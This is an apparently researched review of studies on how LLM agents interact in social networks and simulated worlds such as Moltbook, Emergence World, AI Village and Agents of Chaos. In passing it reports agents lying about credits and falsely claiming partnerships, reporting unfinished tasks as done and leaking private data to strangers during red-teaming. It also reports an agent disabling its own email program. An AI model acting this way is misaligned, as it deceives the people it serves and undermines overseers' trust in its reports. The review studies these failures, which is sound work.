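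Feng and colleagues also found that agents strayed from their public descriptions after their most upvoted post. Among 9,214 agents, the average similarity between posts and description fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They mention no comparison group of agents that weren't rewarded with upvotes, and in their data similarity also falls over an agent's first week regardless. Token trading may have contributed to the drop. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 posts in a fixed format for creating and trading a token called mbc-20, and such posts make up 57.2% of the dataset. If an agent wrote one popular introduction and then began minting tokens, the upvotes would appear to have caused it to drift from its description.

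To look for norms, the researchers grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities that had at least 100 posts, then asked a language model whether each group followed a clear convention. In 130 of the communities, the model classified at least one group as doing so. This shows that posts in a community often follow a pattern, but not how the pattern arose.

The complaints are more convincing evidence that agents react to what other agents do. Agents in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency wrote 886 distinct posts about the token flood, and 305 of those posts were complaints. In one, an agent complained that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". The flood couldn't have been in a language model's training data, so either the agents had seen the token posts or someone had told them about the flood. The reaction was small compared with the roughly 600,000 token posts.

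Hostility also clusters in threads. When a post was hostile, 13.7% of the later comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. Feng and colleagues call this contagion. But the commenters may not have influenced each other, because some subjects provoke hostility by themselves and every commenter can read the original post.

### Communities can change while their members don't

Li, Han and colleagues offer a possible explanation for how agents can share norms without individual agents changing. Their data cover 179,062 agents from 27 January to 6 May, and they studied 42 communities with steady activity. Over 18 weeks, posts became significantly more alike in 12 of the communities and significantly less alike in eight. The communities' vocabularies also became more different from one another.

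They then looked only at agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks. If agents gradually learn to write like their community, these agents should show it most clearly. But these long-standing members did not grow significantly more alike in any of the communities that had grown more alike overall.

Newcomers, by contrast, already wrote like their chosen community in their first post. The average similarity between that post and the community was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for another community picked at random. Agents that wrote more like their community also stayed slightly longer, 3.69 weeks against 3.40. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities become more uniform mainly because agents that already write like their members join and stay.

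Newcomers might also fit in from the start because they adapted before their first post. An agent can read a community's posts minutes before writing its own, and a language model can pick up a style from its context immediately. Its similarity to the community would then be high on arrival and wouldn't increase later. Li, Han and colleagues found that public descriptions explain only 5.6% of the variation in how well newcomers fit, but they couldn't see the agents' full personas or what the agents had read before posting.

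### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Period in 2026 | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 agents | Reply links in both directions | 19.7% |
| Li, Li and Zhou | First few weeks | Agents with at least 10 posts, for drift | Change in content after votes or comments | About zero |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 9,214 agents | Similarity to persona before and after most upvoted post | 0.345 to 0.256 |
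| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 6.7 million comments | Comments with no argumentative connection to the post | 64.6% |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 27 January–6 May | 42 communities | Growing similarity of posts | 12 communities |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January–6 October | 184,909 agents | Growth of upvotes with discussion | Exponent of 0.79 |

Some of these results are compatible. A community can have a clear style even though its members never change, and agents can complain about spam without later changing how they write. Only the results on votes conflict directly. Li, Li and Zhou's comparison with shuffled scores is the better design, but votes are so scarce that a small effect is hard to rule out.

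Results also depend heavily on what researchers remove as spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues flagged 1.1% of comments as spam, while De Marzo and colleagues dropped about half of theirs. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. If a researcher keeps thousands of identical messages, they may look like a strong norm even if one person's script produced them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that public records don't show how far an action was the agent's own decision, so no filter can remove all human steering.

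The datasets also differ in coverage. Feng and colleagues have 3.2 million comments up to the end of February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues have 6.7 million up to 9 March. Li, Han and colleagues have only 1.7 million, although their data run up to May. If a crawler misses a reply, a two-way exchange will look one-way in the data.

Short studies may also miss influence that appears only later. In another network of language-model agents, *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) measured whether agents' writing became more masculine or feminine to match the accounts they followed. It found little sign of this early on, but a modest, statistically significant effect between weeks 33 and 48. Most of the Moltbook studies end well before week 33.

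If an agent saves nothing from its feed, a post can influence it only while the post is in its context. The agent would then write relevant replies, but its behaviour would show almost no lasting change, which is close to what the studies of Moltbook find.

### Influence or similarity?

Suppose that 30% of agents that saw a post about memory files later write about memory files, compared with 10% of agents that didn't see it. The 20-point difference need not be influence. Let $Y(1)$ be 1 if an agent would write about the subject after seeing the post, and $Y(0)$ be 1 if it would do so without seeing it. The difference between the groups is then

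$$\underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid \text{saw}]}_{\text{influence}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid \text{saw}] - E[Y(0) \mid \text{did not see}]}_{\text{prior similarity}}$$

If 25% of the agents that saw the post would have written about memory files anyway, influence accounts for 5 points and prior similarity for 15. But nobody can observe what those agents would have done without the post. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that, in general, observational data on networks can't separate influence from prior similarity.

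Agents on Moltbook are likely to be very similar before they interact. Many run the same few models, start from the same persona template and fetch the same checklist. They may also visit the same communities because their owners share an interest. Knowing which post came first is limited evidence of influence, since two agents with the same model can react to the same news an hour apart without either having seen the other's post. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) has the same problem with Chirper, an older network of agents, where accounts in the same cluster of the follow network post similar things. These accounts may have become alike after following one another or been alike already.

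Influence is easier to detect when researchers know what each agent could see and when the agents copy something new. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes such a case, in which agents that OpenAI was testing passed each other answers on a small public wiki. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory. The analysis covers 1,201 usernames, mostly from one week in June.

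The agents had two names for the fourth round of a test, "R4" and "#4", and newcomers tended to use whichever was on the page they were editing. If $\rho$ is the share of form A on the page, the probability that a newcomer writes A is roughly

$$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the chance of writing A when only B is on the page, and $\mu_B$ is the chance of writing B when only A is. For names coined on the wiki, the two added up to about 0.09 on average. If $\mu_A$ is 0.05 and $\mu_B$ is 0.04, a newcomer to a page where 80% of the uses are A will write A about 78% of the time. For habits that models bring with them, such as capital letters or number formats, the sum was 0.28.

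Agents wrote "R4" on one page and "#4" on another, which a shared model can't easily explain. When one form was more common on the page and the other in the site's most recent edits, agents used the page's form 72% of the time. This is the strongest evidence here that agents outside a laboratory copy one another, and it shows that they can do so without any lasting memory. It isn't proof, because the agents chose their own pages, the logs don't record what they read, and agents with the same task may have shared some wording in their instructions.

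The wiki also shows how a heavy tail can arise even when agents don't prefer popular pages. In a simulation, newcomers either created a page or picked a line at random from a list of the last 100 edits. About 0.5% of pages attracted at least 40 agents, close to the 0.7% on the real wiki. Each edit put a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent was likely to find it.

### What an experiment on a live platform would add

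If a researcher randomly chooses which agents see a post, those who see it and those who don't will be alike on average beforehand. Any later difference between the groups beyond chance is therefore the effect of seeing the post rather than of prior similarity among agents. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) calls for controlled simulations that vary agents' prompts, models, memory and rules of interaction. An experiment on a live platform would also include real owners' personas, months of accumulated notes and ordinary traffic.

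*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that put 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, each with a different persona, model or set of operating rules. An agent with a persona built for explaining averaged 261 words per post or comment, one told to speak rarely averaged 9, and the default agent averaged 92. Changing only the model gave averages from 92 to 216. Each condition had only one agent, so we can't tell how much two identical agents would have differed, but a gap between 9 and 261 words is unlikely to be chance. The study shows that owners' choices affect how agents behave, but it did not test whether agents influence one another. To measure that, the researchers would have had to vary what the agents saw.

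One way to test whether agents change one another's behaviour is to run many identical agents and hide certain posts from a random half of them. Another is to intervene on agents that other people run. In a similar experiment on Reddit users, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) had apparent human and bot accounts give users symbolic awards with different explanations, then tracked what the recipients did next. The awards encouraged direct communication between users, but the researchers conclude that users may be fairly resistant to such simple manipulation. On Moltbook, a researcher could upvote a random half of new posts, or introduce an invented word into randomly chosen communities and track where it later appeared.

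Agents in one group can still read posts by agents in the other, which would make the measured effect too small. Assigning whole communities to each group would reduce this problem, because 85.6% of the agents in Feng and colleagues' data took part in only one community. But Li, Han and colleagues found only 42 communities active enough for their analysis, which is a small number to split between two groups.

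The number of active agents also limits what an experiment can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of agents that write about a subject, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an experiment needs about 3,800 agents in each group. Moltbook's weekly active population peaked near 124,000 and has since fallen by more than a factor of ten, so the two groups together would need over 60% of the agents active in a given week. Meta could run this experiment more easily than an outside researcher because it runs the site and could both randomise the feed and record which posts each agent fetched.

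## What does an open network have that a small experiment leaves out?

Researchers who can't experiment on Moltbook itself can build something smaller, but they have to decide what to leave out. Most tests of agents last minutes or hours and use one model on a task with a clear end. Three projects have kept more of the open setting. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town with ten agents at a time, built by their company, Emergence AI. In AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, agents have worked together on public goals since April 2025. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents chat, email and storage for two weeks and invited twenty researchers to try to break them.

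| | Emergence World | AI Village | Agents of Chaos | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on owners' machines |
| Models | One per world, or four mixed | Many, from several companies | Two | Many |
| Who runs the agents | One company | One organisation | One lab | Thousands of owners |
| Arrivals and departures | Agents can die | Organisers add and retire agents | Fixed group | Anyone can join or leave |
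| How agents meet | Same place, messages, billboard | Shared group chat | Chat servers, email | Ranked feeds |
| End | 15 days | None set | Two weeks | None set |

### Accumulating memory

An agent's notes depend on what happened to it and influence what it does next, so an early accident can make two copies of the same agent behave more and more differently. In AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in its online shop because it kept clicking the wrong buttons. It recorded these failures as faults in the software, so it came to treat each new misclick as another bug. AI Village asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit, but the answer is unknown because only one copy of each model runs there.

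Long-running agents also have to shorten their notes. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village, explains that each agent updates its memory file after 40 actions and summarises the file when it gets too long. Summaries tend to preserve conclusions better than doubts. Suppose each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the caveat "but I only checked half of it". After 20 summaries, the chance that it remains is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A test that ends before the first summary can't show this loss.

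*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes a real case in which Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on some discussion boards were talking in circles and saved a list of threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, the recorded reason changed to a danger that the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". The agent kept avoiding them, but anyone who read only the later file would misunderstand why it started.

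A large store of notes may have little influence on what agents do, though. Agents in the Village write guides for newcomers and histories of past mistakes, then fail to consult them and repeat the mistakes. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a simulated world where written records made information more stable only if later agents used them.

None of the three projects compared agents with memory to otherwise identical agents without it. The experiment in which Zhang and colleagues planted false claims is more direct evidence that notes change later answers, but it covered a few sessions rather than months.

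### Mixed models: the Emergence World study

Emergence AI ran five copies of its town in parallel for 15 days. In four of them, all ten agents ran on one model, a different one in each copy. The fifth mixed the four models. Every copy had the same rules, starting resources, tools and ten roles, such as scientist, explorer and conflict mediator. The agents could talk, write blogs, search the internet, propose laws and vote on them. They had to spend credits to keep up their energy, or they would die.

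The company says it ran each configuration several times with the same broad outcome, but the published figures come from one run per world. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* gives these crime counts:

| World | Alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate activity, 55–85% in favour |
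| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Very active and divided |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 in about four days | Few proposals, most votes in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | No votes |

Whether agents survived did not depend on how orderly their world was. The Gemini world had the most crime, yet all its agents survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and all died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to stay alive. Their deaths look more like a failure of competence than a social collapse.

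Akkil and colleagues also found deception in the Claude world. By checking agents' statements against credit records, they confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent falsely said it had run out of credits, usually while asking others for help. No other world had as many confirmed deceptions. But a message sent to five agents counted as five deceptions, and the 29 messages first flagged in that world came from only about six episodes.

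The agents' instructions also encouraged some of the crime. Each agent had a need called "Influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to raise it, but also described violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommended "physical confrontations". The crime counts therefore reflect how each model handled contradictory instructions in this town, and are a poor guide to how often the same models would misbehave on a site whose instructions don't suggest violence.

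The mixed world is the most relevant to an open network. Akkil and colleagues compare how often each model broke the rules there with how often it did so among copies of itself:

| Model | Agents in the mixed world | Violations per 100 actions among copies | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
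| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

If a model's conduct didn't depend on its company, the single-model worlds would predict the mixed one. Let $a_m$ be the number of actions that model $m$ took in the mixed world and $r_m$ its rate of violations among copies. The predicted number of violations is

$$\hat V = \sum_m a_m r_m$$

The predicted total is about 385 violations, using action counts calculated from the published rates where necessary. The observed total in the paper's breakdown by agent is 237. Most of the difference comes from Grok, which had about 105 predicted violations and 10 observed.

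Akkil and colleagues suggest that the peaceful majority restrained the Grok agents, but there may be a simpler explanation. Violence in the Grok world came in chains of retaliation, beginning on the first day, when one agent punched another and the victim immediately punched back. A Grok agent among agents that rarely hit back would get into fewer fights, even if it was just as ready to retaliate. Either way, testing Grok only among copies of itself would have given a misleading forecast of its behaviour in this group.

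The Claude result has attracted more attention, but it comes from a single episode. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, an agent running on Gemini burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened that agent once and stole from it twice, which were the only violations by either Claude agent.

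Emergence AI describes this as a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its peers. The log fits retaliation better, since Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home. Nobody committed arson in the Claude world, so Kade was never provoked that way there and might have reacted similarly if it had been. The action counts are also weak evidence of a difference between the two worlds. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed world, and if such an episode happened on average once in that many, there would be a 64% chance of seeing none in 1,826 actions.

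Akkil and colleagues also say that violations varied with the model rather than the role. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Each role in that world had only one model, and there was only one published run, so the data can't separate the effects of model, role and luck. Swapping the models between roles and repeating the run would help.

Some of the reported figures conflict. The company's post lists 352 crimes in the mixed world, while the paper lists 237. The paper attributes 28 arsons to one agent in a table but 56 in its account of the same run. The post gives the mixed world's approval rate as between 55% and 85%, while the paper gives it as near or below 55%. These discrepancies don't affect the broad contrast between the worlds, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

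The worlds' crime totals diverged within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that early data could be used to forecast later outcomes. But each world had a different model or mix of models, so knowing which models it used might have predicted the outcome just as well on the first day. One or two agents can also dominate a group of ten, and two Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations in the mixed world. The company chose cheap, fast models rather than the best available, and newer ones have since replaced them.

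A second season began on 29 June 2026 with the same roles. It added unexpected shocks and models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票"杀死"同类*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes seven worlds that ran for 16 days. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from each other without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

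### Different owners, and agents that come and go

In most experiments, one researcher gives all the instructions. On an open network, an agent gets messages from people and agents whose interests may conflict with its owner's. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, reproduced this on a small scale by letting people other than the owner contact each agent. The agents sometimes followed strangers' requests, revealed private information or reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent disabled its own email program while trying to keep a stranger's secret.

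The study shows that an agent can behave acceptably with its owner and still fail once other people can reach it. It doesn't show how common such failures are, because the researchers set out to find them and gave agents more access than OpenClaw's security advice recommends.

An open network also changes as new agents join. A newcomer brings its own persona and habits, and may pick up those of the group. Kimi K2.6 joined the Village in the last days of its 2026 fundraiser and, like the others, was soon posting repeatedly on message boards for agents and then waiting. Tekofsky says it was "possibly" picking up the group's bad habits, but one case isn't enough to show that newcomers do this.

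One new agent can also dominate a small platform. During the same fundraiser, the Village's Claude Opus agent joined ClawPrint, a blogging site with 37 writers. It wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments, or 99.9%, so an average across the site's comments would in effect describe that one agent.

Departures can also mislead an observer. The crime total in Emergence World's mixed town rose quickly, then levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, according to the company's own post. Akkil and colleagues say the levelling off could reflect saturation or growing restraint, but it could have happened without the survivors becoming more peaceful.

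The survivors in that world also tried to add an agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, and two agents published a letter welcoming the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. In AI Village, the organisers add and retire agents, and they eventually removed o3, an OpenAI model, after months in which it spread false information. On an open network, thousands of owners can add or withdraw their agents as they please. Where new accounts are easy to create, an owner can also escape a bad reputation by starting again under another name.

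### Chosen partners and ranked feeds

When agents choose whom to interact with, the mix of the whole population is no longer the mix that each agent meets. Suppose a fraction $q$ of agents are aggressive, and let $r$ measure sorting, from 0 for random meetings to 1 if agents meet only their own kind. The chances of meeting an aggressive agent are then

$$P(\text{aggressive partner} \mid \text{peaceful agent}) = (1-r)q$$

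$$P(\text{aggressive partner} \mid \text{aggressive agent}) = r + (1-r)q$$

If 20% of agents are aggressive and the degree of sorting, $r$, is 0.5, peaceful agents meet an aggressive one in 10% of their encounters and aggressive agents meet another aggressive one in 60% of theirs. With random meetings, both figures would be 20%. If agents fight mainly when others provoke them, sorting would protect the peaceful agents and concentrate fighting among the aggressive ones.

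Agents in Emergence World could choose whom to approach, and they formed different patterns of relationships in different worlds. But Akkil and colleagues didn't compare chosen partners with assigned ones, so we can't tell from their study how much partner choice contributed. On Moltbook, agents tend to write like a community before they join it, which suggests that some sorting happens before any influence.

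In AI Village, by contrast, everyone sees everything. While the agents were organising an event in 2025, o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. The others agreed with it in the group chat, and the search for the list took more than eight hours. A large network with separate communities might have contained the mistake or given it many more places to spread.

A platform's ranking determines which posts get that kind of exposure. Suppose 1,000 new posts appear between an agent's visits and it reads 20 of them. If each agent gets its own random selection, a given post reaches about 2% of agents. If they all get the same top 20, every agent sees those posts and the other 980 go unread. The agents' contexts would also be more similar, so their next posts might become more alike even if they weren't trying to conform.

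Neither Emergence World nor AI Village changed the feed ranking to test its effect. Ranking would be one of the easier features to add to an experiment, because a researcher can give identical groups of agents different feeds and keep everything else the same.

### Live information and real tools

Outside information can make agents change together even if they don't influence each other, as when many react to the same news. An event unrelated to the experiment can also set off a chain of events inside it. Akkil and colleagues gave all five worlds the same schedule of weather and news, so those can't explain why the worlds diverged. But the agents could also search the web, and they may have found different things there.

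When agents have real tools, people and other software also respond to what the agents do. Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting their work on two Village goals, reducing poverty and making a game. Most of the emails contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or about who had adopted the game, and only a few dozen reached a real address. During a later project on kindness, some people regarded the agents' unsolicited thank-you messages as spam. The organisers then told the agents not to send such messages, which changed the conditions for what the agents did next.

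A reply from outside can also start a new false belief. The Village agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and received a polite, probably automated rejection. They saved the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, according to Kozobarich, agents were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A simulated charity with a scripted reply might have prompted the same error, but only if the experimenter had thought to include one.

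Tools can also change what a task measures. In the Village's chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that used Stockfish, a strong chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. If the agents could only have typed moves, the organisers would have learned more about how well they play chess, but would not have seen them take this shortcut.

An open network is also exposed to changes in the outside world. The Village agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the later models were more capable. In 2025, people could join the group chat and help, and a fundraiser run by AI was still a novelty. In 2026, the chat was closed to people, and the agents, who had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to less human interest. That seems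 plausible, but too much changed between the two years to measure the effect of any one cause.

### No end point

A fixed ending can alter what it pays to do. Suppose that two agents interact repeatedly, and each earns $R$ per round when both cooperate. One that cheats earns a larger amount $T$ once, after which cooperation breaks down and each earns only $P$. If there is a probability $\delta$ of another round each time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

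$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

If an agent gets 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperating and 1 after cooperation breaks down, cooperation can last when the chance of another round is at least 50%. If both agents know which round is last, cheating in that round can't be punished later, so agents that reason backwards from the end have no reason to cooperate in earlier rounds either. An experiment with an announced end could therefore show less cooperation than a network that continues. But free exit makes cooperation harder to sustain on an open network, because an agent that cheats can return under a new name and avoid the breakdown. These predictions apply to agents that pursue payoffs consistently, and language-model agents often don't.

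A more basic problem in long-running groups is that agents often can't tell when to stop. In Agents of Chaos, an agent told to check email and respond when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had specified when a message had been dealt with. The researchers refined the instruction over several days and eventually limited replies to unread messages. In a test with one email, the first reply would have counted as a success.

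Agents can also expand a task without getting closer to its goal. When the Village's organisers asked agents how they might use people to do physical tasks, the agents settled on a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an event across 24 time zones. Kozobarich points out that each addition made sense given the one before. The political scientist Andy Hall saw something similar when agents drafting a constitution expanded it from 200 words to nearly 10,000.

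Agents that run continuously don't necessarily act on their own initiative, however. In Agents of Chaos, people prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their timers to pursue a goal on their own. Some of their scheduled tasks also failed until a software upgrade on 10 February, partway through the study. Such interruptions are normal on an open network, so a change in an agent's behaviour may have nothing to do with the other agents.

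### What small experiments do better

The features that make an open network realistic also make it hard to learn what caused what. If agents on Moltbook had received a different checklist in the site's first week, the site might have developed differently, but nobody can restart it to find out. AI Village similarly describes itself as "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment".

Repetition shows how much of a result is chance. Suppose a researcher compares crime in two kinds of world, with $n$ runs of each, and the count varies between identical runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

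$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 60 crimes, the standard error is about 85 with one run of each kind and 20 with 18 of each. With only one run of each kind, the researcher can't estimate $\sigma$. Researchers who ran the same world of fifty agents ten times could therefore study how predictable it was. The same can't be done for the Emergence World towns, because only one run of each was published.

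Small experiments also let researchers change one thing at a time. During a Village competition to play computer games, agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored better than they would have alone. The organisers then ran the task again with no sharing in the group chat, and agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first. The comparison was small, but it is better evidence for the effect of communication than months of chat logs, because it shows what agents do without communicating.

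TerraLingua encouraged agents in one condition to be more creative. Those agents produced more written work in the short term but spent less effort gathering resources, and their society became less stable. If the agents had become more creative on their own, an observer couldn't have told whether creativity had caused the instability or something else had caused both.

An experiment's result may still depend on features that the experiment left out. A rule that keeps ten copies of one model peaceful might fail in a mixed group, or work there only if agents can avoid each other. Eight such features are memory, mixed populations, free entry, chosen partners, live information, real tools, ranking and an indefinite future. Testing every combination is rarely practical. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 256 combinations, and ten runs of each would require 2,560 worlds. Observing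 open networks can help researchers choose which few combinations to build.

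## How can a change of a few words alter what a group of agents decides?

Two runs of the same group of agents with the same settings will usually produce different transcripts. The difference begins with one token, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic can be enough to cause it. A change in one agent's wording can reach all the others and sometimes alter the final decision.

### How two runs part

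Suppose a model gives one token a 95% chance and another 5% at every step. Two separate runs pick the same token with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. The chance that they still match is 37% after 10 tokens and under 1% after 50. Once they differ, each run continues from a different context, which changes the probabilities of every later token.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how soon repeated runs of a coding agent diverge. They collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of 500 software bugs and compared attempts at the same bug token by token. With the model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and at token 56 at a temperature of zero. With Qwen3-32B, it came at token 9 at a temperature of 0.6 and at token 32 at zero.

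In one case, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. The wording may not have caused the different results by itself, since the runs had many later chances to diverge.

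### Rounding errors at temperature zero

Identical prompts often get different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

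The order in which a server adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is processing together, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Other people's traffic can therefore change a model's scores slightly. The company asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

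Errors this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. One reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points when the only changes were the number and type of processors and how many requests they handled together.

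Engineers can remove much of this noise. Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions and got 1,000 identical answers, but the fix slowed a separate speed test from 26 seconds to 42. Different types of processor can still round differently. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made the model's main calculations match exactly on three generations of Nvidia chips.

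But exact arithmetic doesn't make outputs repeatable if the prompt changes. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt included the date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the outputs for up to 37.6% of prompts. An agent on a social platform also reads a feed that changes by the minute, so nobody could exactly reproduce a week of its behaviour, even with exact arithmetic.

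### A committee that hears the same case in different words

*Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studies how such differences affect a group. Five agents discuss a policy question with three options for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent writes an argument of up to 110 words and divides a total of 1.0 among the options to show its preferences. Each agent sees the last 15 arguments and a table of everyone's latest preferences. At the end, the agents vote privately.

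A later version of the paper, titled *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, adds the test with changed wording. The researchers ran the model Qwen2.5-7B on a single processor, in a setup where exact reruns gave identical transcripts. They then wrote 20 versions of each question, checking by hand that the meaning stayed the same, and the committees' preferences still diverged.

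To measure the divergence, let $\bar p_t^{(i)}$ be the five agents' average preferences in round $t$ of run $i$. With $R$ runs, the average distance between two runs is

$$D(t) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left\lVert \bar p_t^{(i)} - \bar p_t^{(j)} \right\rVert$$

The growth rate $\lambda$ is the slope of the straight line that best fits $\log D(t)$ from round 3 to round 20. If the fit is good, then

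$$D(t) \approx D(3)\,e^{\lambda (t-3)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ per round, the gap doubles in about seven rounds ($\ln 2 / 0.1 \approx 6.9$) and grows about 5.5-fold from round 3 to round 20.

The fitted rates below come from a separate test in which Shimao and colleagues reran committees on a health-care question about 20 times without changing anything. They used commercial services at temperature zero, and the initial differences between runs came from variation in the servers. Some committees had assigned roles, including a chair and an advocate for welfare.

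| Committee | λ per round | Doubling time | Growth, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5-fold |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5-fold |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0-fold |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4-fold |

Shimao and colleagues score decisions by fragility, the share of runs that don't end in the most common decision. In their supplementary data on an immigration question, a committee with roles appears to have a fragility of 0.45 when rerun (nine of 20 runs) and 0.33 when the question was phrased in six ways (two of six). The committee without roles apparently reached the same decision every time.

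### What makes a committee less stable

Support for the paper's main claim about roles is weaker across all 12 questions than on the health-care question alone. At temperature zero, adding roles to a one-model committee raised $\lambda$ on six questions and lowered it on six. The average rose from 0.025 to 0.037, but much of that increase comes from the immigration question, where $\lambda$ went from 0.0045 to 0.0838.

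On that question, the chair seems to matter most. Removing the chair's instructions cut $\lambda$ from 0.0838 to 0.0304, a larger drop than removing any other role's instructions caused. The chair has to combine the other agents' views, and it changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, compared with 0.7 or less for the others. Removing its instructions also lowered $\lambda$ on the four other questions tested, though the drop could be due to chance in three of them.

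Shortening the agents' memory of the discussion from 15 arguments to three lowered $\lambda$ on all four questions where the researchers tried it. That fits the idea that differences persist because agents keep rereading them. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 barely changed $\lambda$ for committees with roles on the immigration question, from 0.0838 to 0.0822.

The effect of mixing models is harder to interpret. The mixed committee included Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a committee of only that model, without roles, had a $\lambda$ of 0.0693 on the immigration question. The mixed committee may therefore diverge because it contains one volatile model, rather than because its members differ. Comparing it with a separate committee for each of the five models on the same question would help settle this.

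### Is this chaos?

In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules and never settles into a repeating pattern, and two starting points separate exponentially however close together they are. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, give the standard formula, in which a small initial difference $\delta(0)$ grows as

$$\lVert\delta(t)\rVert \approx \lVert\delta(0)\rVert\, e^{\lambda t}$$

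Here $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. Shimao and colleagues use the same name for their fitted slope.

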